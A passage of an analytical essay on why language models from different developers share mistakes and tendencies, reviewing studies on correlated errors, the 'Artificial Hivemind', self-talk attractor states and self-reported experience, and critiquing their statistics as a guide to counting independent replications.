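Shared mistakes are better evidence of a link between two models than shared correct answers. Two competent models agree on most factual questions because both are right. If two unrelated models each answer 90% of questions correctly, they give the same answer at least 81% of the time. When two such models both get a four-option question wrong and choose at random among the three wrong options, they pick the same one a third of the time. If two models do so much more often, something other than chance must explain it.

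In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on whether each of many software packages was relevant to cryptography, and about 8% of the votes were yes. The number of yes votes per package varied 3.1 times as much as it would have if every vote were an independent draw with that probability. The paper divides five by 3.1 to get 1.6, which it treats as the number of independent evaluations. But this method counts agreement on correct answers as a lack of independence. Some packages are relevant and most are not, so good models should tend to vote alike. Five models that were always right would count as a single evaluation, even if they had no common history.

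### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. The team used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032. For each pair of models, the team counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

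On Helm, the average pair agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% for random guesses. On Hugging Face, the average pair agreed on 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guesses, which is lower because most of the questions had ten options. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random guesses would.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs agreed most. Belonging to the same company added 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more. On Helm, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. An experimenter who replicates a Claude result on another company's best model has therefore probably chosen one whose mistakes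 are unusually similar to Claude's.

Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Unrelated models could hardly give the same wrong answer to about 3,000 questions, so one probably derives from the other, or both from a third.

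Shared mistakes also affect how one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others' answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A similar bias is likely in studies that use a language model to decide whether agents have developed the same myth.

### Tempting wrong answers

Random guessing is too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every question one wrong option attracts 75% of the models that err, and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two unrelated models that err will then agree with probability

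0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.59

This is almost exactly the Helm figure. Tempting wrong answers could also explain why accurate models agree more. A weak model may choose any of the three wrong options, while a better one can rule out two of them, leaving only one. Two models that rule out the same two options would agree whenever they both erred, even if they had learned from entirely different texts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are "closer" to correct, and that some questions are harder than others. They call for a measure that allows for both.

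Other tests suggest that tempting wrong options are a major reason models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If the fifteen had been independent and each right 80% of the time, the majority would have been right on more than 99% of questions.

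*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, reports that the most popular wrong option received 65% of the wrong answers in Arabic, 62% in Japanese and 53% in Amharic. It compares these figures with 33% for an even spread, but that baseline is too low because the most popular option is identified after the answers are in. If three models err on an item and guess at random among three wrong options, the most popular one receives 63% of their answers on average. This average approaches 33% only when very many models err on the same item.

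Models may make the same mistakes because a question misleads everyone or because the models have something in common. Comparing them with people can help to tell these causes apart. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gave people and AI agents 500 questions about collections of documents. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both answered about 82% correctly, but they often failed on different questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of results match only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.24 between people and Gemini and 0.4 to 0.6 between models of similar ability. Models therefore have some weaknesses in common that people do not share. These weaknesses need not come from training, because the agents all searched with the same keyword method, BM25, and retrieval failures made up 43% of the mistakes that Gemini made and people did not.

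*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that does not require people. To test whether two models make the same mistakes unusually often, it takes all the other models in the study and calculates, for each question, how often two of their wrong answers match. If a question has a tempting wrong option, the other models will choose it too, which raises the expected agreement. This method is good for finding pairs that are more alike than the rest, but it cannot detect what every model has inherited, because a mistake common to all of them becomes part of the baseline.

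### Errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted real events. The 568 yes-or-no questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and were all settled between 2019 and 2025. Each model estimated the probability of a yes, and its error on a question was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. Because the models made their predictions in 2025, they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro therefore also left out the 154 questions on which all three were right and nearly certain, and the mean rose to 0.78. Putting 0.78 into the formula for three models gives

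*n*_eff = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78) ≈ 1.2

so three companies' models would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives approximately 1.3, but that is the ceiling, 1/0.77, which applies to an unlimited number of such models.

The correlation is a poor measure of how the models depend on one another, because each error contains the same outcome. Imagine three random number generators that each output a number between 0 and 1 for every question, and suppose that half the questions end in yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random numbers a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Two generators' errors share only the outcome, so their correlation is

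0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Three generators with nothing in common would therefore seem nearly as dependent on one another as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini do. Climate scientists found the same effect when they compared independent models with a single observed record.

The three models were much better than random numbers, with mean squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18 where random numbers would have 0.33. But good forecasters' errors can be just as correlated. Two people who both put a coin toss at 50% will make identical errors on every toss, even if they have never met. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research on other material. People's errors on these 568 questions would probably correlate more strongly, since they too would share the outcomes. Calculating the correlation between individual Metaculus forecasters'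 errors would give a fair comparison.

Another of Spiro's results is closer to evidence of inheritance. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of a yes outcome in much the same subjects as the models did. On technology, both overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. Across five subjects, the human and model biases correlated at 0.87, and Spiro infers that the models picked up human biases from their training text. But five subjects are very few, and the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

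Errors of estimation also depend on the correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which models made rough guesses at unknown quantities, handled this more carefully. It measured shared errors beyond the trend with the quantity's size that all the models showed, and it checked the answer key. The audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. The errors of different models still correlated at 0.59, so thirty answers from different models would count as about 1.65 independent answers. Models from one family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, which fits the small effect of a shared company on Helm.

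### Answer letters and one weak model

Researchers can test whether two models fail on the same questions, as well as whether they give the same wrong answer. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, they should all get the questions that need it wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this with 24 models from ten families and 500 multiple-choice questions.

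Ali made a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, entering 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Strong models are right more often than weak ones, so any two columns are somewhat correlated. To account for this, Ali fitted a statistical model in which each language model has a single level of skill, and simulated many tables from it. Ali then looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more than expected from the simulations, and found one clear group.

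To find out why the questions grouped together, Ali asked each one four times, moving the options along by one letter each time. If the questions were grouped by content, they should have stayed together when the letters changed. Instead, membership in the group followed the letter of the correct answer (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" to 81% of the questions when the options were in their original order, and so seemed to know the questions whose answer was A. Without that model, the pattern fell within the range that a single level of skill could produce, although a smaller excess remained.

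Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model chose the right answer in all four positions where it could appear. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among the letters passes this test on at most one question in 256, on average. The remaining structure was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

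This does not refute Kim and colleagues, because a table of right and wrong answers doesn't show which wrong answer each model chose. Letter preferences could have raised their figure, since the leaderboards don't rotate the answer options, but a mild preference adds little. If two models both favor one wrong letter, picking it half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, they agree on 37.5% of their shared mistakes, compared with 33% if they had no preference. Ali's models were mostly small, and the test would probably miss a weakness that affected only a few questions. Still, a single peculiar model created a pattern that looked like a gap in knowledge shared by many models.

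Ali's tests on single models are more relevant to agent experiments. When a model answered the same questions many times independently, its results on different questions were not linked. When all the questions in one round shared the same worked examples in the prompt, the model got groups of them right or wrong together. Agents that share a harness are in a similar position.

### Different targets, different numbers

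The effective number also depends on what the researcher counts as agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their mistakes. The nine were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three sets of questions, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kind of question with 32 models and calculated the effective number in three ways.

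| What the calculation compares | Effective number for 32 models |
|---|---|
| Whether each model matched the standard answer | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| How far the panel's spread of answers was from the spread among people | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| How many different directions the models' errors took | 4.2 to 6.5 |

The third calculation replaces the mean correlation in the ordinary formula with the mean of the squared correlations, which are smaller. If every pair of 32 judges had a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary formula would give 1.9 and the squared version 3.7. Both numbers are correct, but the first describes how much averaging the judges reduces their error, and the second describes how varied their errors are.

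Li and colleagues also looked for better panels of five or seven judges. Replacing at most two of the most accurate judges with others ranked between 15th and 32nd raised the third measure by 25 to 56% and made the panel's majority answer slightly more accurate. The best models gave largely the same answers, so someone choosing a model for a replication may learn more from a middling one that behaves differently than from the strongest competing model.

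None of these numbers can be used as ρ in a study of cultural items. Hard questions and tempting options create correlation among test answers, whereas a cultural item such as a harvest festival has no correct answer. The value of ρ would also vary among cultural items. Based on Hamilton and Mimno's stories, Claude and Gemini would count as hardly more than one source for the lighthouse but as nearly two for the name Elias.

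### The Artificial Hivemind

Requests with no single right answer are closer to what agents do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such requests and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, 25 of which are covered in the main paper. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

The team measured the similarity between two answers by converting each into a vector with a program from OpenAI and taking the cosine between the vectors. Answers from a single model were very repetitive. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8.

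The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.82 with a version of Qwen and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some answers shared exact phrases. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success, though both models came from the same company.

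The team also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. If each model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

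Jiang and colleagues say that the "exact causes remain unclear" because companies keep their training details secret, but they suggest shared data pipelines and contamination by model-written text. Their choice of test requests may also be part of the explanation. The requests came from WildChat, and a model trained on that collection may have learned OpenAI's answers to them. A researcher could check this by writing new requests of the same kind and seeing whether the similarity falls. Distillation may also contribute, since the American agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4o.

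### A stricter comparison

Similarity scores mean little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests as theirs, and these had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy. Any two sensible answers to the same request, whoever writes them, will be far more alike than an answer about oxygen in the air and an introduction to an invented religion.

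Their own baseline uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues had shared with them the answers of 43 of the original models. They sorted the answers by idea once with a clustering program and once by having a language model name the main idea of each answer. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.72 with the clustering program and 0.70 with the language model.

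| Two answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| To different requests | about 0.11 |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| To the same request, by different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| To the same request, by one model | usually above 0.8 |

The first two rows are medians from Schaeffer and colleagues, and the last two are averages from Jiang and colleagues. Both groups compared texts with the same program but used partly different models and requests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, answers from the least similar pairs of models seem about as alike as two answers with different ideas, while answers from the most similar pairs seem as alike as two answers from one model.

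Schaeffer and colleagues do find that some effect remains. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. That is about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, which was 20 to 32% depending on how the ideas were separated. But the 61% comes from a test of how much single models repeat themselves, so it gives little information about how alike two companies' models are, which is what matters for replication.

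The claim about two clusters holds up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. Some answers made several comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original models' answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers have one dominant idea and many rare ones, which the two-dimensional map hid because it kept less than half of the variation in the new answers. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. In the current text of their paper, Jiang and colleagues refer more cautiously to two visible regions on the map, and say that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

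In this example, the correction makes matters worse for anyone counting replications. If models split evenly between two metaphors, two unrelated models would agree about half the time. When four out of five answers mention a river, two models will usually agree, even with no contact and no shared prompt beyond the request.

The wording of the request also affects how much the answers agree. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other phrasings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied by most of their measures. Under the strongest, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A similarity figure for two families measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to agents given another.

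### A comparison with people

Comparing models' answers with pairs chosen to express different ideas still does not show whether models are more alike than people. People asked for a metaphor about time would also often say that it is a river, so their answers would also be more alike than those pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

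Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, had already compared models with people, using standard creativity tests instead of chatbot requests. They asked 102 people and a set of models to think of unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a hammer, write chains of up to twenty words starting from a word such as "candle", and list ten unrelated words. Their statistical tests used one model from each of seven developers. Because these lists have a fixed format, a shared writing style is less likely to be mistaken for shared ideas.

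The models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Asking the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's. Wenger and Kenett removed twelve suspicious participants, but some of the others may have used chatbots. That would have made the people's answers more alike, so it cannot explain the result. They also planned to compare the results with older answers that people had given in person, before chatbots were common.

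This is good evidence that the seven developers' models have more in common than the task requires, but it doesn't show how much of the likeness comes from shared training text. The people who took the test had different life experiences, while every model was given the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. Giving the models different characters to play would show how much of their similarity depends on that role.

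### The baseline for a shared culture

People are the right comparison for a claim that models narrow human expression, but a claim that two agent societies developed the same culture through interaction needs a comparison with the answers each model family gives alone. Suppose that groups of Claude agents and groups of GPT agents both adopt the motto "time is a river". People might seldom choose the same motto, but that would only show that models are more alike than people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, four out of five solo answers mention a river, so the match is no surprise. If both groups had chosen a glacier, which appears in 2.9% of the solo answers, something in their common situation would have to explain it.

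To extend this comparison to a whole culture, an experimenter needs three rates: how often a Claude group and a GPT group arrive at the same item, how often a solo Claude and a solo GPT do, and how often two separate groups of the same family do. The last rate shows how reproducible the item is. She should use the same measure of sameness throughout, preferably one she has checked against people's judgements, because two answers with a similarity of 0.8 can contain quite different ideas.

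Suppose solo models from the two families propose the same festival in 60% of pairs. If the groups also match in 60%, they are no more alike than the solo models, and the replication adds no evidence of interaction. A rise to 90% would show that the group setting pushes both families in the same direction, but the cause could as easily be a longer prompt or a shared harness as the exchange of messages. A fall to 20% would be stronger evidence of interaction if groups of the same family also stopped agreeing with one another, since accidents of conversation should lead each group to a different choice. Detecting this effect requires counting matches within families as well as between them.

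## What models of different families say when left talking to themselves

To judge whether agents developed a story together, a researcher needs to know what their model writes when it responds only to its own text. Several teams have measured this by letting two copies of one model talk to each other with no person taking part. Such a conversation can run as long as one between different agents, but both speakers learned the same things in training.

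### Claude's spiritual bliss

In May 2025, Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, which describes its testing. Anthropic gave the copies minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emoji, or messages made of blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a process tends to settle into from many starting points. The company says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

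Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, an average of 96 times. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "love" in 95%. The spiral emoji, which fills some of the published excerpts, appeared in only 16.5%, and one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals in the set.

When the copies could stop at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically finished before the mantras and silences began. Agent experiments often run for a fixed number of turns, so they may produce endings that a model allowed to stop would never reach. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests, even though these gave Claude a specific task or role, some of them harmful.

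### Two hundred conversations with one model

The 200 conversations are very good evidence about Claude Opus 4. All of them contained the word "consciousness", which would happen less than one time in twenty if the true rate were below 98.5%. They are weak evidence about language models in general, because they all came from the same trained model. Any peculiarity of that model would affect all 200, giving them a correlation of 1 in the formula for the effective number of replications, so they count as one source.

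Other Claude models add little evidence. Anthropic saw the state in several of them, and in *Claude Finds God*, an interview about their work at the company, Bowman and Fish say that its strength and character varied. Bowman adds that the models differ in their pretraining data and in the kinds and proportions of later training, so comparing them cannot show where the behaviour comes from. Successive Claude models are like successive versions of one climate model, which were close together when Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by output.

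Repetition within a family does help show whether the bliss came from accidents of conversation or from inherited content. Accidents should have led separate conversations to different endings, but nearly all of them went the same way, as expected if the content was inherited.

### What later Claude models do

Anthropic ran the experiment on a range of its models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, holding 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model. The opening prompts gave the models permission to act freely, in varying words.

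| Model | Most common topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | how far the exchange is a performance (46%) | exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 37 for Mythos Preview.

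Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's, but the change of topic is smaller than it looks from these figures. The uncertainty that Mythos Preview discusses is mostly about its own experience, and in one of the published openings it asks the other copy what its experience is like right now. With broader categories, many of its conversations might have counted as being about consciousness.

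The disappearance of the ending is harder to explain away, and it is evidence against the idea that web text decides how these conversations end. Bloggers and journalists wrote a great deal about the bliss state after May 2025. Bowman thinks that descriptions of Claude's behaviour in the training data, especially of undesirable behaviour, help cause that behaviour. If so, later models should have been more inclined to bliss. Anthropic's other changes to training apparently outweighed any such effect, whether or not the company meant them to. Because a habit can fade between versions, as the invented expert Elena Vasquez did from Claude's answers, an experimenter needs a baseline from the exact version she uses.

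### Where other developers' models end up

In February 2026, a researcher ran a similar but much smaller experiment on models from several developers. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns, once for each of five open-ended prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drifted into engineering, designing ever more elaborate systems and protocols. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ended in strings of excited pseudo-scientific words. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Each model ended in roughly the same way for all five prompts. Five runs are weak evidence, though, since a model that ended a certain way only 55% of the time would do so in all five about one time in twenty.

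GPT-5.2's habit of designing systems persisted when the researcher told it to avoid doing so. It complied for about twenty turns, then produced a branching decision procedure. When he also told it to talk about climbing, it did, but it analysed falls as chains of failures in a technical system.

The most informative runs used Ai2's OLMo 3, because Ai2 publishes versions of the model from different stages of post-training. Midway through training on example answers, two copies repeated the same paragraphs word for word. After training on preference data, the conversations were varied again, and one became a fantasy story about Elara, a name that OLMo also overuses when it writes alone. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations ended in zen-like talk. All these versions had the same pretraining, so the web text they were pretrained on cannot explain the differences between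 them. The evidence is one person's reading of a few conversations per version, but a larger study could repeat the test with the same public models.

The researcher also paired different models. A Claude model and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", which stood for recognition between AIs, wrote a covenant to honour it, and eventually fell silent. The colour's name looks like interactional content, as "Ledgar" was. The covenant and the silence look inherited, since Claude on its own had long tended towards solemnity and silence. Nobody ran the two models separately on the same prompt to check.

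### Debates between models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports a more systematic comparison. Two agents debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, one in favour and one against. The agents ran on the same model in some debates and on different models in others. The number of models is seven in the abstract, ten in the description of the method and eight in the results on endings.

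Ko and Geiping turned each message into a vector, subtracted the average for its topic, and plotted how the debates moved. Debates between copies of the same model started close together for all the models, then separated, with each model's debates ending in their own region. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies give similar single answers to the same request. Both findings can be true, because a leaning that dominates after twenty turns may barely show in a short answer.

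The main statistic behind the separate endings is weaker than it looks. For each model *A*, Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance from its final messages to those of the nearest other model *B*, and divide it by *W*(*A*), the average squared distance of *A*'s final messages from their own centre. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the eight scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. But with μ for the centre of each set, the average squared distance between two sets is always

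*d*²(*A*, *B*) = |μ_A − μ_B|² + *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*)

This contains *W*(*A*), so the score is always at least 1. Two models with identical distributions of endings would score 2, and four of the eight scored lower.

Other results in the paper support the claim better. A judge model rated how often agents commented on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 when talking with its own copy, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 scored 0.123 for agreement and Nvidia's Nemotron scored 0.837, although each model's agents were told to take opposite sides. The regions persisted when both agents were neutral discussants, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates.

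To measure how one model affects another, they compared three endings. Call *A*'s ending with its own copy *s_A*, *B*'s ending with its own copy *s_B*, and *A*'s ending in a debate with *B* *m*. The pull on *A* is

α = (*m* − *s_A*) · (*s_B* − *s_A*) / |*s_B* − *s_A*|²

The pull is 0 if the partner makes no difference and 1 if *A* ends as far along as *B* does with its own copy. The average pull was highest on GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.665, and lowest on Claude Haiku, at 0.266.

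These figures probably overstate the influence, for the same reason that unrelated climate models seem to share errors. The formula subtracts *s_A* twice, so chance variation in *s_A* makes *A* appear to move towards its partner. If two models' endings came from the same distribution, α would average exactly 0.5 even if neither model affected the other, because swapping *s_A* and *s_B* would turn α into 1 − α. The error shrinks as the real distance between the models grows. Ko and Geiping could remove it by running each model against its copy twice and using a separate run for each subtraction.

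The asymmetry between models is better supported, because both of the pulls it compares contain this error and because the judge model's ratings agree with it. Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash each moved towards Claude Haiku by about 0.5 more than Haiku moved towards them, though Qwen 3.5 pulled Haiku nearly as much as Haiku pulled it. Agents also commented on the conversation more when paired with Haiku than when paired with copies of themselves. So when several families share one group, the result may largely reflect whichever model moves least towards the others. On Moltbook, most agents probably ran on Claude, so it would not be surprising if a Kimi agent there began to write like Claude.

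### How a slight leaning grows

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 ended their conversations in different places, and OLMo's ending changed during post-training. Common web text therefore does not decide on its own where conversations end, and each developer's choices clearly matter. Families that share most of their pretraining data can still differ in what they do over a long exchange. This helps anyone counting replications, because a cultural item that appears in both families despite those differences is less likely to be one developer's quirk.

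An ending found in only one family did not necessarily come from interaction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Alexander compares the bliss state to asking ChatGPT to copy a picture, and then each new copy, hundreds of times. Each copy changes the people slightly in the same direction, until they become grotesque caricatures. He suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, that the character who best fits those traits is "kind of a hippie", and that two such characters reinforce each other. This tendency is too small to affect an answer about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when each message builds on the last. Alexander presents this as a theory, and nobody has tested it directly.

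A small tendency can build up over a long conversation. If 1% of a model's text is spiritual at first and each turn multiplies the odds of such text by 1.2, the share is about 3.5% after seven turns and 71% after thirty. This fits Anthropic's finding that conversations which ended early typically did not reach the bliss. If another developer's model started from the same 1% but multiplied the odds by only 1.1, its share after thirty turns would be 15%. Two models that are almost identical in a single answer can therefore differ greatly by the end of a long conversation, and this difference does not show that their training had little in common.

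Bowman thinks Alexander's account is about right, but Fish points out a shift that it does not obviously predict. If conversations merely amplified their first theme, talk of consciousness should become deeper and deeper philosophy, but instead it gives way to ecstatic gratitude and then to calm near-silence. Bowman's description of the sequence suggests that this happens because the copies exhaust their subject, reach a natural stopping point, thank each other, and then have to carry on. Models that must continue after saying goodbye have little left to write except more goodbyes, which fits Mythos Preview's circular talk about concluding and the farewell loops that OLMo's finished versions sometimes fell into. If so, all families would share the need to fill the remaining turns, and each model's training would determine what it fills them with.

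Suppose a team puts twenty Claude Opus 4 agents in one village and twenty GPT-5.2 agents in another, and the first village founds a contemplative order while the second drafts a constitution with numbered procedures. Two copies of each model would probably have gone the same way on their own, so the difference is weak evidence that each society developed its own culture. A solo baseline of one answer would miss this because the tendency barely shows in the first turn. The baseline needs as many turns as the agents had, with the model responding either to its own earlier text or to a copy of itself.

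### Similar words for an inner state

One study claims that the families do converge, at least when they describe themselves. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested two GPT, three Claude and two Gemini models. They prompted each model to focus on its own focus, stay with the present state, and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. They ran 50 trials per model in each condition. In the control conditions, the model first wrote a history of the Roman Empire, first wrote ideas about consciousness, or got the question with no preparation.

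After the self-referential prompt, the models reported an experience in 66 to 100% of trials. In the controls, six of the seven almost never did. The seventh, Claude Opus 4, reported an experience in every trial even without preparation, so the prompt could not raise its rate.

The claim about convergence comes from another test, in which each model described its current state in exactly five adjectives. Berg and colleagues collected 20 answers per model in each condition, turned them into vectors, and averaged the similarity of all pairs. The average was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt, 0.628 after the Roman history, 0.603 with no preparation and 0.587 after the ideas about consciousness. Berg and colleagues argue that the three families should have answered differently because they "were trained independently with different corpora, architectures, and fine-tuning regimens". In their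 view, the agreement suggests a common attractor.

The premise is doubtful, because developers who train on web text collect much of the same writing about attention, awareness and the present moment. An instruction to focus on focusing, without abstract explanation, closely resembles a meditation instruction. Models that have learned how people describe meditation should choose similar adjectives. Berg and colleagues concede that the reports may draw on human self-description in the training text. They reply that, if so, asking for ideas about consciousness should have had the same effect, and it did not. But that request calls for an essay, whereas the self-referential prompt calls for immediate, present-tense description, and models learn different vocabulary from each kind of text.

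They also argue from an experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Suppressing internal features linked to deception and role-play raised the share of trials in which the model claimed to be conscious to 96%, and amplifying them lowered it to 16%. This is evidence about whether that one model is pretending when it makes the claim. It can't show why GPT, Claude and Gemini choose similar words, since a model can repeat what it has read without pretending.

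The measured convergence is also small, and the averages do not separate convergence between developers from convergence within one. The 9,591 pairs in the self-referential condition are all the possible pairs among 139 answers, including pairs written by one model or by two models from the same developer. With seven models and 20 answers each, these make up about a third of the total. If answers from the same developer became 0.085 more alike and answers from different developers did not change, the average would rise by 0.029, which is the whole gap between the self-referential prompt and the Roman history. The pair counts for two of the controls correspond to 147 and 160 answers, although the design allows only 140.

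Berg and colleagues report a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ that the gap of 0.029 arose by chance. They calculated this by treating thousands of pairs as separate observations, but each answer appears in 138 of those pairs, and all the answers come from three developers' models. Tylor's count of peoples had the same fault. The answers here come from at most three independent sources.

Two later papers are evidence against a common inner state, though neither is conclusive. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports that Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5-32B, which "share no training pipeline", use overlapping words when they examine themselves. It also compares those words with the models' internal activity. In Llama, "loop" is associated with activity that resembles the activity just before it, while in Qwen, "mirror" and "expand" are associated with the strength of regular fluctuations. If one kind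 of state had produced the shared vocabulary, the same words should have tracked the same activity in both models. The mismatch is easier to explain if both models learned the vocabulary from text, which can happen even with separate training pipelines.

*Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) measured how much repeated answers to the same question differ in what they claim. Reports of experience varied most, followed by answers to unresolvable philosophical questions, then answers to questions with a checkable answer. A strong attractor should have made the reports more alike across trials. The five-adjective format leaves little room for differences, so it may have hidden some of this variety.

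### What would rescue the claim

Berg and colleagues could repair part of the analysis with the answers they already have. They could compare only answers from different developers' models, and shuffle whole models between conditions instead of treating pairs as independent. If the similarity between GPT, Claude and Gemini still rose clearly, the convergence would be real, though its cause would be unknown.

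A better control would keep the form of the prompt and change its object. The model could focus on a candle flame, stay with its present state, and keep feeding its descriptions back. If the adjectives became just as similar, the meditative style would explain the result. If they became similar only when the model attended to itself, self-reference would matter. People could also follow the original instruction, which would show whether anyone who does such an exercise uses the same few words.

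Neither control makes the families' training independent. For that, a researcher needs models that were not trained on the relevant text, or at least models whose training text she can search. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) put one of Berg and colleagues' prompts to small open models, and the conclusion in its title counts against the claim. But Berg and colleagues found stronger effects in larger and newer models, so small ones may be a poor test. Training a larger model without writing on meditation and consciousness would be expensive, and filters miss subtle hints, as the experiments on hidden preferences showed. If such a model still described itself in the same words, that would be strong evidence that self-reference produces the description. Suppose the chance of this result is 0.8 if self-reference produces the description and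 0.1 if the training text does. One such model would then favour self-reference by 8 to 1.

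## The naming game, a test of whether interaction adds anything

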